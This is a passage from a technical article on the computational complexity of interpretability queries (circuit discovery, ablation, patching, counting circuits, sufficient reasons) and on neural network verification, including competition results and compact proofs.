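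The same difficulties affect circuits. A circuit that leaves out the neuron indicating whether the encoder accepts always outputs 0, so it is faithful exactly when no input makes the encoder accept. But language models have a limited context length. For a fixed length, one prompt on which the circuit and the model differ is a short proof that the circuit is unfaithful, so the check is back in coNP.

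### Searching on top of the check

The global query is to find a small circuit that is faithful on every input. This requires a search in addition to the coNP-complete check, which puts the query in Sigma-2. Adolfi and colleagues show that it is also Sigma-2-hard by a reduction from Minimum DNF Tautology.

A DNF formula joins terms with "or", and each term joins variables or their negations with "and". The formula is a tautology if it is true under every assignment. Minimum DNF Tautology is the problem of deciding whether k of the terms in a given tautology form a tautology by themselves. Checking one selection of terms is already coNP-complete, because a selection fails exactly when some assignment makes all its terms false.

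Of the six terms "a", "not a", "a and b", "a and not b", "not a and b" and "not a and not b", the first two are enough to cover every truth assignment to a and b, and so are the last four.

The reduction turns a formula with V variables and T terms into a network with these layers:

- The input layer has one neuron per variable.
- The first hidden layer has two neurons per variable, one that copies it and one that negates it.
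- The second hidden layer has an AND gate for each term, plus one extra neuron, the gadget.
- The third hidden layer has a second AND gate for each term, which receives that term's first gate and the gadget.
- The output neuron adds up the last gates and outputs 1 if the sum is above zero.

The gadget receives input from all 2V copying and negating neurons with weight 1 and has bias −(V − 1). On any input, exactly one neuron of each pair is active, so the gadget's inputs sum to V and its activation is 1. If a circuit lacks any of these neurons, at most V − 1 are active on some input. The gadget then has activation 0 and shuts off every term, so the circuit outputs 0. The printed proof omits the minus sign from the bias. With that bias, the gadget for a formula with two or more variables would stay active whichever of these neurons the circuit left out.

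Since the formula is a tautology, the full network outputs 1 on every input, and a faithful circuit must do the same. It has to keep the inputs, all the copying and negating neurons, the gadget and the output neuron, a total of 3V + 2 neurons. Each term it uses adds two more. A faithful circuit of at most 3V + 2k + 2 neurons therefore exists exactly when some k of the terms form a tautology.

With two variables and six terms, the network has 20 neurons. The circuit for "a" and "not a" has 12, and the one for the other four terms has 16. (The published proof uses terms with three parts, but shorter ones work if their gates have matching biases.) Without the gadget, the first circuit could also drop both neurons for b, which its terms don't use. A circuit's size would then depend on which variables its terms use as well as how many terms it has, so a size limit would no longer be equivalent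 to a limit on the number of terms.

As with the network built from a graph, the search stays hard even for someone who knows what every neuron does.

Such a search can still use a SAT solver. The solver proposes a circuit that is faithful on a short list of inputs, and a verifier looks for an input where the circuit is not faithful. If the verifier finds one, it is added to the list and the solver proposes another circuit. Suppose the solver may use two of the six terms and the list starts with a = b = 1.

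| Inputs on the list, as (a, b) | Terms proposed | Input where they fail |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | "a and b", "a and not b" | (0, 1) |
| (1, 1), (0, 1) | "a and b", "not a and b" | (1, 0) |
| (1, 1), (0, 1), (1, 0) | "a", "not a and b" | (0, 0) |
| all four | "a", "not a" | none |

Each round uses one search in NP and one check in coNP, and solvers often handle both well. But the number of rounds can grow exponentially. In this example, the list had to include every possible input before the procedure found the right answer.

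Adolfi and colleagues suggest that the gap between NP and Sigma-2 partly explains "interpretability illusions", where a circuit looks faithful on test data but fails on other inputs. The difficulty of checking a circuit seems a more direct explanation. Nobody can run a circuit on every input, whichever method produced it, so failures outside the test data easily go unnoticed.

### What verifiers can handle

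An annual competition shows how many problems verifiers can solve in practice. In 2025 it had eight teams and 25 sets of problems, and the winner was α,β-CROWN, a verifier that uses graphics processors to compute bounds (Kaulen, Ladner et al., *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, 2025). α,β-CROWN won again in 2026 against twelve other tools, solving 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track (Ladner, Kaulen et al., *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, 2026). The runner-up, Vibecheck, solved 3,108, and a deliberately simple baseline solved 1,551. Vibecheck's developers created it in two months with Claude Code, an AI coding tool.

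The table shows some of the 2026 results, with the number of problems that the most successful tool solved.

| Problem set | Parameters per network | Inputs covered | Solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 13,000 | ranges of 5 inputs | 186 of 186 |
| Safety certificates for controllers | 1,000 to 4,000 | a whole bounded space of 2 to 6 dimensions | 12 of 12 |
| Encoded logical formulas | 100 to 35,000 | all values from 0 to 1 of 2 to 100 inputs | 100 of 100 |
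| CIFAR-100 image classifiers | 2.5 to 3.8 million | small changes to one image | 160 of 200 |
| VGG-16 image classifier | 138 million | small changes to one image | 18 of 18 |

Verifying the collision-avoidance networks has become much faster. The first attempts took anywhere from seconds to days, and some runs never finished. In 2026, three tools solved all 186 problems with a time limit of under two minutes per problem.

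The size of the input region matters at least as much as the size of the network. VGG-16 has 138 million parameters, but its problems involve only slight changes to a single image, sometimes to just one pixel. The controllers come closest to a check on all inputs, but they have at most six inputs and a few thousand parameters. The formula networks have up to 100 inputs, but they encode random formulas small enough for ordinary SAT solvers to solve easily.

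Some image classifiers remain difficult to verify even for inputs near a single image. The organisers describe a test of six classifiers trained to be easy to verify, with 10,000 properties each. With a limit of 1,000 seconds, α,β-CROWN ran out of time on 2,994 of the 60,000 properties. For one network, it ran out of time on 14% of the properties.

Verification is far less advanced for transformers. The vision transformers in the 2026 competition had only 68,000 to 76,000 parameters, and their designers had reduced the number of layers and attention heads and replaced the usual normalisation to make them easier to verify. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) reaches GPT-2, a language model with 124 million parameters, by testing whether its next-word prediction stays the same under tiny changes to the numbers that represent the prompt. The method multiplies an estimated error by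 a safety factor. A factor of 1.5 produced some wrong certificates. A factor of 2 produced none in 450 tests, but for changes up to one particular size it reduced the share of predictions certified from 54% to 40%. Because the factor comes from experiment, the certificates are strong evidence but not proof.

Verifiers also make mistakes. In the 2026 competition, Ladner and colleagues counted 94 results from the fourth-placed tool, NeuralSAT, and one from the winner that were incorrect or lacked a valid counterexample. Rounding also causes problems, because verifiers often reason about exact numbers while networks run with rounded ones. An input very close to the decision threshold can count as a disagreement on one machine but not on another. The organisers hope to eventually require tools to produce proofs that a separate program can check, as SAT solvers already do.

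### Proofs that use an explanation

A verifier has no information about how the network works. An explanation of the mechanism could make a proof shorter by showing which cases behave alike. In 2024 Gross and colleagues tested this idea in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*. They proved lower bounds on a model's accuracy and compared the bounds with the computation each proof needed.

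The models were transformers with one layer, a single attention head and no perceptron layers, trained to output the largest of a few numbers. With four numbers from 0 to 63, there are 64⁴ possible inputs, about 16.8 million. The longest proof consists of running the model on every input, which gives its exact accuracy. This accuracy averaged 99.9% over 151 models trained from different random starting points.

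Shorter proofs rely on how the model solves the task. The attention head gives more weight to larger numbers, then copies the number it attends to into the output. A proof can therefore group inputs that share the same largest number and the same last number, which determines how the head distributes its attention. For each group, the proof bounds how much the remaining numbers could interfere at most, and counts the group as correct only if the right answer still gets the highest score. The computation then grows with the cube of the number of possible values instead of the fourth power or more. This approach guaranteed about 95% accuracy.

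Proofs that took less than cubic time had to replace some of the model's matrices with simpler approximations and bound the error. One of these proofs guaranteed about 82% accuracy, and some of the shortest guaranteed less than half. Across 102 proof strategies, shorter proofs seemed to require more understanding of the mechanism, and a more faithful understanding gave tighter bounds.

The loss came mainly from what the approximations left out. These errors look like noise and probably mostly cancel when the model runs. But a proof that does not examine them one by one must allow for the case where they all push towards the wrong answer, and this worst-case allowance grows with each step. Gross and colleagues saw this as a central obstacle to compact proofs. The obstacle is likely to grow with model size, because a larger model has more steps at which such errors can build up.

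Later work extended the method to networks with perceptron layers. Yip and colleagues studied models that add numbers modulo a fixed number, and found that the neurons in the perceptron layer act like the thin rectangles used to approximate the area under a curve. This let them bound the layer's behaviour without checking it on each pair of inputs. Wu and colleagues studied networks trained to combine permutations of five objects. Their explanation led to a proof about three times as fast as running every input, and it guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45% of the networks. Explanations from earlier work on the same task gave no useful guarantee, although researchers had found them convincing. Compact proofs can therefore expose gaps in an explanation that tests on samples miss.

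All these models have few enough inputs to test exhaustively, so the researchers can measure how much accuracy each proof loses. A language model has too many inputs for this comparison, and it is unclear whether a proof much shorter than exhaustive testing exists.

### When a short explanation should exist

Some globally faithful circuits probably have no short proof of their faithfulness, but trained networks might be an exception, because their good performance is not a coincidence. The Alignment Research Center's 2025 paper *A computational no-coincidence principle* turns this intuition into a conjecture. It builds on mathematician Timothy Gowers's informal principle that an apparently outrageous coincidence in mathematics always has a reason. For example, if 11% of the digits of π were threes, mathematicians would expect to find an explanation, even if they could not prove it.

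The conjecture concerns reversible logic circuits, which are arrangements of logic gates that never give two different inputs the same output. These circuits are complete programs, not parts of a neural network. Each takes 3n bits and outputs 3n bits. The coincidence is that no input ending in n zeros gives an output ending in n zeros. Since 2²ⁿ inputs end in n zeros, and a random output ends in n zeros with probability 2⁻ⁿ, about 2ⁿ such cases should occur by chance. For n = 10 that is 1,024 cases, and the probability of none is roughly e^(−1024), or 1 in 10⁴⁴⁵.

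Some logic circuits have the property for an obvious reason. For example, a circuit that flips every bit turns final zeros into final ones. The conjecture is that whenever a circuit has the property, there is a reason that can be checked efficiently. More precisely, the conjecture is that there is a polynomial-time verification program V, which takes a logic circuit and a short piece of advice, such that every circuit with the property has some advice that makes V accept, while 99% of random circuits have none.

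If V had to reject every logic circuit without the property, the conjecture would be equivalent to NP = coNP, because deciding whether the property holds is coNP-hard. Given any formula F, we can build a logic circuit that takes three blocks of bits, x, y and z, and flips the bits of z if x does not satisfy F. When z is all zeros, the output ends in zeros exactly when x satisfies F. The property therefore holds if and only if F is unsatisfiable. The conjecture only requires V to reject nearly all random logic circuits, so V may accept some that lack the property.

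Such mistakes are unavoidable. Suppose a logic circuit leaves the first n bits unchanged and scrambles the other 2n without any visible pattern. It has the property by chance with probability about 1/e, or 37%. V must accept every logic circuit that has the property, and the only structure the advice can describe here is that the first n bits stay the same. V should therefore accept on that basis, even though most logic circuits of this kind lack the property. The advice is evidence that the property is plausible, but it isn't a proof.

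An earlier version of the conjecture used logic circuits that output 1 on every input. It failed partly because V could try a few random inputs and accept if all the outputs were 1, without using the advice. The bound on sampling explains why this works, since random inputs would soon turn up a 0 if the logic circuit output 0 often. In the current version, an input that breaks the pattern may be too rare for sampling to find, so V needs information about the logic circuit's internal structure.

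The idea applies to neural networks only if random networks behave unpredictably enough to make a coincidence surprising. Wide networks with random weights have nearly independent outputs if their activation function is nonlinear and averages zero over normally distributed inputs. Tanh, a smooth S-shaped function, meets this condition, but ReLU meets it only when shifted to average zero.

The Alignment Research Center hopes to explain the surprising fact that a trained network has far lower error on its training data than a random network. These explanations need not be understandable to humans. The center wants to use them in programs that detect when a model is behaving normally for an unusual reason, or that estimate the risk of rare failures. Circuit discovery instead looks for small parts of a network that a researcher can study, but both approaches need a way to check an explanation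 without running the network on every input.

The conjecture remains open, and the center expects that it may be impossible to prove from the standard axioms of mathematics. The center also says that a disproof could make it lose faith in explanations of this kind and change its research direction. *Amplifying the computational no coincidence conjecture* shows that, under one further assumption, the conjecture implies much stronger versions of itself. Even if true, the conjecture would guarantee only that short evidence exists, and finding that evidence could still be intractable.

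The center's researchers have since turned to a more modest comparison with sampling, in perceptrons with random weights. The talk *Low probability estimation* describes a "matching sampling principle", the conjecture that an algorithm that works from the network's structure can estimate any quantity that random sampling can, at least as well.

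## Ablation, patching, necessary neurons and counting circuits

A sufficient circuit has to work alone, but many experiments keep the whole network, change a few neurons and observe the output. Adolfi and colleagues also formalized the most common of these experiments as queries. The table states them as yes/no questions with a size limit k, except for the last, whose answer is a number. The queries don't allow changes to the output neuron, because that would make most of them trivial.

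| Query | Question | Use of the answer | One input | Every input |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ablation | Can removing at most k neurons change the output? | Finding neurons the network depends on | NP-complete | NP-hard |
| Clamping | Can fixing at most k neurons at a given value change the output? | Switching a behaviour on or off | NP-complete | NP-hard |
| Patching | Can at most k activations from another input transfer that input's output? | Steering and editing | NP-complete | NP-hard |
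| Necessary circuit | Do some k neurons include a member of every sufficient circuit? | Finding key steps, disabling a behaviour despite backups | NP-hard | NP-hard |
| Robustness | Does the output survive the removal of any k neurons? | Measuring redundancy | coNP-complete | coNP-complete |
| Concept neurons | Do at least k neurons respond to a concept and not to others? | Editing a concept | polynomial time, for listed examples | open |
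| Counting | How many sufficient circuits have at most k neurons? | Judging whether a circuit is one of many | #P-complete | #P-hard |

The queries marked NP-hard all lie in Sigma-2, and Adolfi and colleagues leave open whether they are complete for it.

The query about concept neurons (the gnostic neurons from the opening section) is the only easy one, because each neuron can be tested separately. It remains easy if we also require that silencing each neuron changes some behaviour, since checking this adds only a few runs per neuron. The other queries depend on what neurons do in combination.

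### Removing and clamping neurons

To prove the ablation query NP-hard, Adolfi and colleagues add inhibition to the network built from a graph. Each vertex neuron now receives 1 from one neuron and −2 from another, its inhibitor, so its activation is relu(1 − 2) = 0. No edge neuron is active, and the output is 0. Removing an inhibitor raises the activation of its vertex neuron to 1. The output neuron still needs k(k−1)/2 active edge neurons, and k removals activate that many only if the k vertices form a clique. In the earlier graph, with a triangle a, b, c and an extra vertex d attached to c, the only three removals that flip the output are those of the inhibitors of a, b and c.

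Clamping neurons at zero is the same as ablating them, but a researcher may also want to switch neurons on. Finding which neurons to switch on is NP-hard even with one hidden layer. The proof uses the same kind of network, with silent inputs as the vertex neurons and a clamping value of 1. The published version overlooks that a researcher could clamp edge neurons directly. This breaks the argument for k = 3, since clamping any three edge neurons would also work. The argument still holds for k ≥ 4, because k clamps can activate k(k−1)/2 edge neurons only if they are applied to the vertices of a clique.

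The robustness query is the complement of the ablation query. A network is robust to the removal of any k neurons exactly when removing k or fewer never changes the output. On the input (1, 1), the small AND network from the start gives the same output after losing any one hidden neuron, but not after losing both p and q. A single set whose removal changes the output refutes robustness, so the query is in coNP, and it is in fact coNP-complete. It becomes feasible when only a small group of neurons is in question.

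The two queries differ when they cover all inputs. Global ablation, as Adolfi and colleagues define it, requires the output to change on every input, so the removal must reverse every one of the classifier's outputs. Global robustness fails if one removal changes the output on one input. The removed set and that input together form a short refutation, so global robustness is also in coNP. Adolfi and colleagues placed it only in a larger class, but they proved it coNP-hard, so it is coNP-complete.

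### Transferring an output by patching

An ablation can change an output for reasons that have little to do with the content of the input. In *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, Yavuz (2026) picked twelve neurons in Qwen3-0.6B, a small language model, by how much zeroing them weakened its answers to questions about capital cities. Zeroing them all cut the model's margin in favour of the right answer by 27%, while zeroing twelve random neurons had almost no effect. But replacing the chosen neurons' activations with those from other capital questions also had almost no effect. Their activations were nearly constant across questions, so the answers depended on a steady signal with no apparent information about the particular city.

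Patching tests more directly than ablation what information neurons carry. The problem is to find the smallest set of neurons that transfers an output from one input to another. Adolfi and colleagues prove that this is hard by a reduction from Dominating Set, the NP-complete problem of finding k vertices in a graph such that every other vertex is joined to at least one of them.

Their network has one input per vertex and a hidden neuron that copies it. Each vertex also has an AND gate, which receives the copies for that vertex and all its neighbours. The output is 1 only if every AND gate is off, so it is 0 when all inputs are 1 and 1 when all inputs are 0. Patching a copy from the all-zeros run into the all-ones run turns off the gates of its vertex and that vertex's neighbours, so patching k copies flips the output exactly when their vertices form a dominating set. In the four-vertex graph,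 c is joined to every other vertex, so patching its copy alone is enough. Patching only a's copy leaves d's gate on, but patching the copies for both a and d also flips the output.

In the proof, neurons after the patch recompute their activations, but the printed definition keeps everything outside the patch at its activations on the original input. Taken literally, that definition makes the query easy for a single input, because only patches in the last hidden layer can affect the output, and each shifts the final sum by a fixed amount. Taking the most helpful shifts first then gives the smallest patch. With recomputation, finding a smallest patch is hard, although a quasi-minimal one is easy to find.

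Yavuz solved a small version of the query in real models by brute force. The models answered two-step questions. For example, to reach the answer Scar, a model first had to identify Simba as the main character of *The Lion King*. For each question, Yavuz chose twelve neurons and patched in their activations from a question about the first step alone. In three models with 1 to 1.7 billion parameters, this made the model rank the intermediate answer, such as Simba, above the final one for 28 of 32 questions. Patching twelve random neurons never had this effect.

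Yavuz tested all 4,096 subsets of twelve chosen neurons. For the *Lion King* question, the smallest patch that changed the preferred answer had four neurons in Qwen3-1.7B, eight in Llama-3.2-1B and seven in Gemma-3-1B. For some other questions, patching one neuron was enough. A smaller patch might exist that includes neurons outside the chosen twelve, but finding the smallest in the whole model would mean searching all its neurons.

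The neurons' effects were nearly additive, and fewer than 2% of pairs interacted strongly. When effects are additive, choosing the strongest neurons first gives a patch close to the smallest possible, so these groups are much easier cases than the networks in the hardness proofs. But Yavuz selected neurons by their individual effects, which could have missed neurons that matter only in combination.

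### Neurons that no sufficient circuit can avoid

Even when removing a neuron breaks a behaviour, the remaining neurons may still contain a circuit for that behaviour. Suppose three hidden neurons s, t and v all have activation 1, and the sum at the output neuron is s + t − v − ½. The full sum is ½, so the output is 1. Removing s lowers the sum to −½ and changes the output to 0. Removing v as well raises the sum back to ½ and restores the output to 1, so {t} is a sufficient circuit that excludes s.

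A necessary circuit shares at least one neuron with every sufficient circuit, so once it is removed, no part of the remaining network can reproduce the output on its own. In this example, {s} and {t} are each sufficient, so a necessary circuit must contain both s and t. Adolfi and colleagues sometimes describe necessary circuits as the neurons that all sufficient circuits share, but there may be no such neurons. Here, {s} and {t} have no hidden neuron in common.

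The hardness proof uses Hitting Set, the problem of deciding whether some k elements include a member of every set in a given collection. For the sets {1,2}, {2,3} and {3,4}, the network looks like this:

- The input neuron has activation 1 whatever the input is.
- Four element neurons, one for each number, copy it.
- Three set neurons, one for each set, are AND gates that receive the set's two elements.
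- The output neuron adds up the set neurons and outputs 1 if the sum is above zero.

Each set neuron needs a bias of −(size of the set − 1), which is −1 for a set of two. The paper prints a bias of −(size of the set), but then no set neuron would ever be active. For a set of two, for example, relu(1 + 1 − 2) = 0.

A sufficient circuit must contain at least one set neuron and both of its elements. Element neuron 2 belongs to the circuits for {1,2} and {2,3} but not to the circuit for {3,4}, and no other hidden neuron belongs to all three. Each of the three circuits contains neuron 2 or neuron 3, so {2,3} is a smallest necessary circuit, as are {1,3} and {2,4}. Including a set neuron cannot make a necessary circuit smaller, because any sufficient circuit that uses the set neuron also contains its elements, so one of them can replace it. The smallest necessary circuit therefore has the same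 size as the smallest hitting set.

This works only if the input and output neurons are ineligible. Every sufficient circuit contains both, so either one would be a necessary circuit of size 1 and the answer would always be yes. This exclusion is an unstated assumption of the published proof.

In general, even checking a proposed necessary circuit requires a search, because the remaining neurons must contain no sufficient circuit. The necessary-circuit query is therefore in Sigma-2 even for a single input, whereas the single-input ablation and patching queries are in NP.

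### Counting sufficient circuits

Redundancy makes circuits easier to find, but Adolfi and colleagues point out that it also produces competing explanations. A researcher who has found one circuit would therefore want to know how many others exist.

The proof about sufficient circuits builds a network from a graph, and the network's faithful circuits within the size limit correspond one-to-one with the graph's cliques of k vertices. Counting those cliques is #P-complete, so counting the circuits that are faithful on one input is #P-complete too. The network and the clique circuits all copy their input, so they agree on every input, which makes counting the circuits that are faithful on all inputs #P-hard. This second problem may not be in #P, because there is no known quick way to check that a circuit is faithful on every input.

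Counting sufficient circuits can be hard even when finding a smallest one is easy. One example is a network with a single hidden layer whose neurons all have activation 1 and feed the output neuron through different positive weights. Keeping the neurons with the largest weights until their sum passes the threshold gives a smallest sufficient circuit. Counting the sufficient circuits requires counting all the selections of neurons whose weights sum past the threshold. This is the #P-complete problem that Barceló and colleagues describe for a single perceptron, where switched-on features correspond to the kept neurons here.

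Checking whether a circuit is the only one within a size limit doesn't require an exact count, but it is still hard. Deciding whether a second one exists is NP-complete, so no efficient method can do it in general unless P = NP. The proof adds k new vertices to the graph, all joined to one another but to nothing else. These form a clique, which gives one known circuit within the limit, and a second exists exactly when the original graph has a clique of size k.

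Some of the circuits in a count differ only in which extra neurons they include. The small AND network has five circuits, and three of them are {p} with one or both of the other neurons added.

### How many explanations fit one network

In small enough networks, researchers can count explanations by checking every candidate. Méloux and colleagues (2025) did this in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* with small multilayer perceptrons they trained on Boolean functions. They tested two strategies that interpretability researchers use. The first finds a circuit that reproduces the network's behaviour and then interprets what its parts compute. The second starts from a candidate algorithm and looks for groups of neurons whose activations play the roles of its variables, using interventions to check the match.

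Neither strategy gave a unique answer. In a network trained to compute XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true, 85 circuits reproduced the behaviour. Searching from algorithms instead gave 159 valid mappings onto the network. One circuit could have several valid interpretations, several algorithms could match the same network, and one algorithm could match different parts of it. In a network trained on images of handwritten digits, Méloux and colleagues found 3,209 valid circuits.

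Language models are too large for this kind of enumeration, but Yavuz looked for alternatives within the twelve-neuron groups. Among the questions where patching the whole group changed the model's preferred answer, Yavuz found two patches that shared no neurons and could each change the answer for 3 of 10 questions in Qwen3-1.7B, 7 of 10 in Llama-3.2-1B and 7 of 8 in Gemma-3-1B. Such pairs existed for 13 of the 15 questions on which a model was less confident, but for 4 of the 13 on which it was more confident. Yavuz chose the confidence cutoff after seeing some of the results, so this pattern needs to be tested on new data. Yavuz also cites Chen and colleagues, who found structurally different faithful circuits for the same task in large language models. In one very sparse circuit, no single edge was indispensable.

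### Whether uniqueness matters

Two sufficient circuits, such as {p} and {q, r} in the AND network, are compatible. Claims about them conflict when someone calls one of them the mechanism, or infers that removing it would stop the behaviour.

Méloux and colleagues allow several standards for judging an explanation. A pragmatist may accept any explanation that predicts the network's behaviour and lets people manipulate it. Someone who thinks understanding requires a unique explanation needs stricter criteria than current research applies. Another option is to require an explanation to pass several complementary tests.

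The pragmatic standard is better suited to steering a model than to removing a dangerous ability. Steering requires only one patch that works, but removal means disabling every circuit that could supply the ability, which requires a necessary circuit.

Alternative circuits are also a problem for audits. The EU AI Act requires providers to document the general logic of high-risk systems. In *Explanation Multiplicity*, Mahale (2026) argues that a circuit is useful evidence for such documentation only if a second competent analyst would reach a compatible conclusion. Mahale tested this on GPT-2 small, which had to complete sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to" with the right name. Mahale varied seven choices, including the ablation method and the faithfulness metric, and took every setting from published code.

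Of 15,840 combinations, 7,561 yielded a circuit. The median pair of circuits shared 4% of their edges. Mahale used fixed rules to turn each circuit into a statement about which layers were mainly responsible and how large the circuit was. The statements differed for 73% of pairs. The most common statement was that early layers were mainly responsible for the behaviour, and the second most common was that late layers were.

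Circuits that look different may still do the same thing. Bayat Makou and colleagues found such circuits when they varied the input statistics and kept the task fixed. In Mahale's experiment, however, the circuits' functional agreement was barely above chance.

Circuit size accounts for much of the disagreement. When Mahale compared only circuits of equal size and dropped size from the statements, 27% of pairs still disagreed about the layers. Different ablation methods and metrics also define different queries, so some of the conflict is between answers to different queries rather than between several answers to the same one. Auditors could agree on the query in advance, but fixing the metric, the most influential choice, still left 59% of pairs with different statements.

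## Explaining a decision by input features

Circuit queries are about the parts of a network that produce an output. An older group of queries treats the model as a whole and is about the input features that determine its decision. The complexity of these older queries depends on the kind of model, so it can be used to compare neural networks with models usually considered easier to understand.

### Sufficient and contrastive reasons

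Suppose a loan model approves everyone who has both a job and savings, and everyone who has no debts. This rule has the form "(x₁ and x₂) or not x₃", which Wäldchen, Macdonald and colleagues (2019) write as a small ReLU network in *The Computational Complexity of Understanding Network Decisions*. The model approves an applicant who has a job, savings and no debts.

A sufficient reason, as defined in the opening section, is a set of features whose values fix the output whatever the other features are. A contrastive reason is a set of features that can be changed to flip the output while the other features stay the same. The last column of the table gives the share of approvals when the features in the set keep the applicant's values and every other feature is equally likely to be 0 or 1.

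| Set of features | Sufficient reason | Contrastive reason | Share approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | no | no | 5/8 |
| job | no | no | 3/4 |
| savings | no | no | 3/4 |
| debts | yes | no | 1 |
| job, savings | yes | no | 1 |
| job, debts | yes | yes | 1 |
| savings, debts | yes | yes | 1 |
| all three | yes | yes | 1 |

The smallest sufficient reason is the absence of debts. Having a job and savings is also a sufficient reason, and it is subset-minimal, since neither feature is enough without the other. To lose the approval, the applicant would have to take on debts and lose either the job or the savings, so the smallest contrastive reasons have two features.

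A set of features is contrastive exactly when the features outside it are not a sufficient reason. Every sufficient reason therefore shares a feature with every contrastive reason, just as every sufficient circuit shares a neuron with every necessary circuit.

### Trees, perceptrons and networks compared

Barceló and colleagues classified four queries for three kinds of model. A decision tree tests one feature at a time and branches on the result until it reaches a decision.

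| Query | Decision tree | Single perceptron | Multilayer perceptron |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find the smallest change that flips the output | polynomial | polynomial | NP-complete |
| Find the smallest sufficient reason | NP-complete | polynomial | Sigma-2-complete |
| Check a proposed sufficient reason | polynomial | polynomial | coNP-complete |
| Count the completions that give a 1 | polynomial | #P-complete | #P-complete |

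For a single perceptron, a greedy method finds the smallest sufficient reason. Take the output step(3a − 5b − 2c) on the input a = 1, b = 0, c = 1, where the sum is 1 and the output is 1. With no feature fixed, the sum can fall as low as −7. Fixing b at 0 raises this minimum by 5, and fixing a at 1 raises it by 3. Fixing c at 1 does not raise it, because 1 is already the worst value for c. A sufficient reason must raise the minimum by at least 7, so the smallest one is {a, b}. Each feature's contribution is independent of the others, so taking the largest contributions first always gives the smallest reason. The same method finds the smallest change that flips the output, which here is changing b alone, since that lowers the sum to −4.

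In a decision tree, a feature's contribution to the decision can depend on the values of other features. A proposed reason is easy to check by deleting the branches that contradict its fixed values and seeing whether all the leaves that remain reachable give the same decision. Finding the smallest reason is hard, which Barceló and colleagues prove using dominating sets in directed graphs without cycles. Every vertex outside a dominating set has an edge pointing to it from a vertex inside.

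The example uses the four-vertex graph from the earlier sections, with its edges directed as a→b, a→c, b→c and c→d. The decision tree has one feature per vertex and tests d, c, b and a in that order until it finds a 0. If it finds none, it accepts. Otherwise, it tests the vertices with an edge into the vertex whose feature is 0 and accepts if any of them is 1. In the input to explain, every feature is 1.

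A set of features is a sufficient reason for this input exactly when its vertices form a dominating set. If a vertex outside the set had no edge from a vertex in the set, another input could match this input on the set but have 0 for that vertex and for every vertex pointing to it, and the tree would reject it. In this graph, every sufficient reason must include a, because a has no incoming edge, and must include c or d to cover d. The smallest sufficient reasons are therefore {a, c} and {a, d}.

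Counting completions reverses the order of the two simpler models, with trees now easier than perceptrons. In a tree over n features, a leaf d tests deep covers 2ⁿ⁻ᵈ inputs, so adding these numbers over the accepting leaves gives the count. A tree for the loan rule can test debts first, then the job, then savings. One accepting leaf covers four inputs and another covers one, which gives the 5 out of 8 in the table. Counting is hard for perceptrons only because their weights can have many digits. If the weights are small integers, dynamic programming finds the count in polynomial time. For multilayer perceptrons, counting is #P-complete even with small weights.

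These classes do not separate shallow networks from deep ones, because the hardness proofs work for networks with only a few layers. Barceló and colleagues separated them using a finer measure that treats the number of changed features as a small parameter. They showed that finding the smallest change is strictly harder for networks with 36 layers than for networks with 6, given a standard kind of assumption about the classes involved and a limit on the number of digits per weight.

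### Why networks sit a level higher

For a decision tree, the smallest-reason query is in NP because a proposed set of features can be checked in polynomial time. For a multilayer perceptron, checking a proposed set is already coNP-complete, as the clause-checking network in the opening section showed. The query must also search for a set that passes this check, which puts it in Sigma-2, like the global query for circuits.

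Finding the smallest change also involves choosing features, but this query stays in NP because running the network once on the changed input verifies an answer. Barceló and colleagues prove it NP-hard with a network that takes a set of a graph's vertices as input and outputs 1 when the set includes an endpoint of every edge. On the all-zeros input, the smallest change that flips the output is the smallest such set, and finding that set is an NP-complete problem. In the four-vertex graph, changing a and c is enough.

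The proof that finding a smallest sufficient reason is Sigma-2-hard starts from a problem about formulas that join terms with "or". The problem is to decide whether k parts of a given term are enough to make the whole formula true. For the formula "c or (a and b)", the term "a and b" and k = 1, the answer is no, because neither a nor b is enough alone. But for a network that computes this formula, {c} is a sufficient reason of size 1 on the input (1, 1, 1), so a direct translation would give the wrong answer, yes.

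The solution is to make k + 1 copies of every variable outside the term. With k = 1, the network computes "c₁ or (a and b)" and "c₂ or (a and b)", and outputs 1 only if both are true. Fixing c₁ does not affect the second formula, and fixing both c₁ and c₂ exceeds the limit of one feature. In general, fixing k features leaves at least one copy of the formula with no outside variable fixed, so only fixing variables in the chosen term can help.

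A subset-minimal reason is easier to find than a smallest one. One procedure starts with all the features and removes each in turn if the rest are still sufficient. One pass is enough because adding features never makes a sufficient reason insufficient, so a feature that couldn't be removed earlier still can't be removed after the set shrinks. *Bound Propagation meets Constraint Simplification* (2026) describes this procedure for neural networks. With n features, it takes n checks, each a verification problem in coNP, rather than a search through all the sets.

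### One hidden layer is enough

Adolfi and colleagues proved that finding the smallest sufficient reason is NP-hard even for networks with one hidden layer. Their proof reuses the network built from a graph in the circuit proof, but with the vertices as input features. The output is still 1 only if at least k(k−1)/2 edge neurons are active, and the input to explain has every feature set to 1.

All the weights between layers are positive, so the worst case for a proposed reason is that every other feature is 0. An edge neuron is then active only if the reason contains both of its endpoints. A reason with k features therefore keeps the output at 1 exactly when its k vertices form a clique. In the four-vertex graph with k = 3, {a, b, c} is the only set of three features that keeps three edge neurons active.

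Checking a proposed reason in this network takes a single run with the other features set to 0. The only difficulty is choosing the features, as in the search for the smallest circuit on one input. The proof therefore shows only NP-hardness, while Barceló and colleagues proved the stronger Sigma-2-hardness with deeper networks.

Finding a reason is still hard when we look only for short ones. There are about 2.6 × 10²³ ways to choose 10 features out of 1,000, and the query is W[1]-hard in the size of the reason, so theorists don't expect any algorithm whose running time grows faster than polynomially only in that size. The search is feasible when the model has few inputs. With 20 features, an exhaustive search checks about 3.5 billion combinations of a set and a setting of the features outside it, which a computer can manage.

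### What the other features may do

Sufficient reasons often include most of the features, because they must hold for every setting of the others, however unlikely. Several weaker definitions limit the values the other features can take. The simplest fixes them at baseline values, such as black for image pixels. Checking a proposed reason then takes one run of the network, and Bassan, Eliav and Gur (2025) prove in *Explain Yourself, Briefly! Self-Explaining Neural Networks with Concise Sufficient Reasons* that finding the smallest reason is NP-complete. If the other features can instead vary within a small range around their original values, finding the smallest reason is still Sigma-2-complete.

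#### High probability instead of certainty

Fixing the features in a probabilistic sufficient reason keeps the output the same with at least a chosen probability δ when the other features are random. For the loan applicant, having a job is such a reason at δ = 0.7, because it gives a 75% chance of approval.

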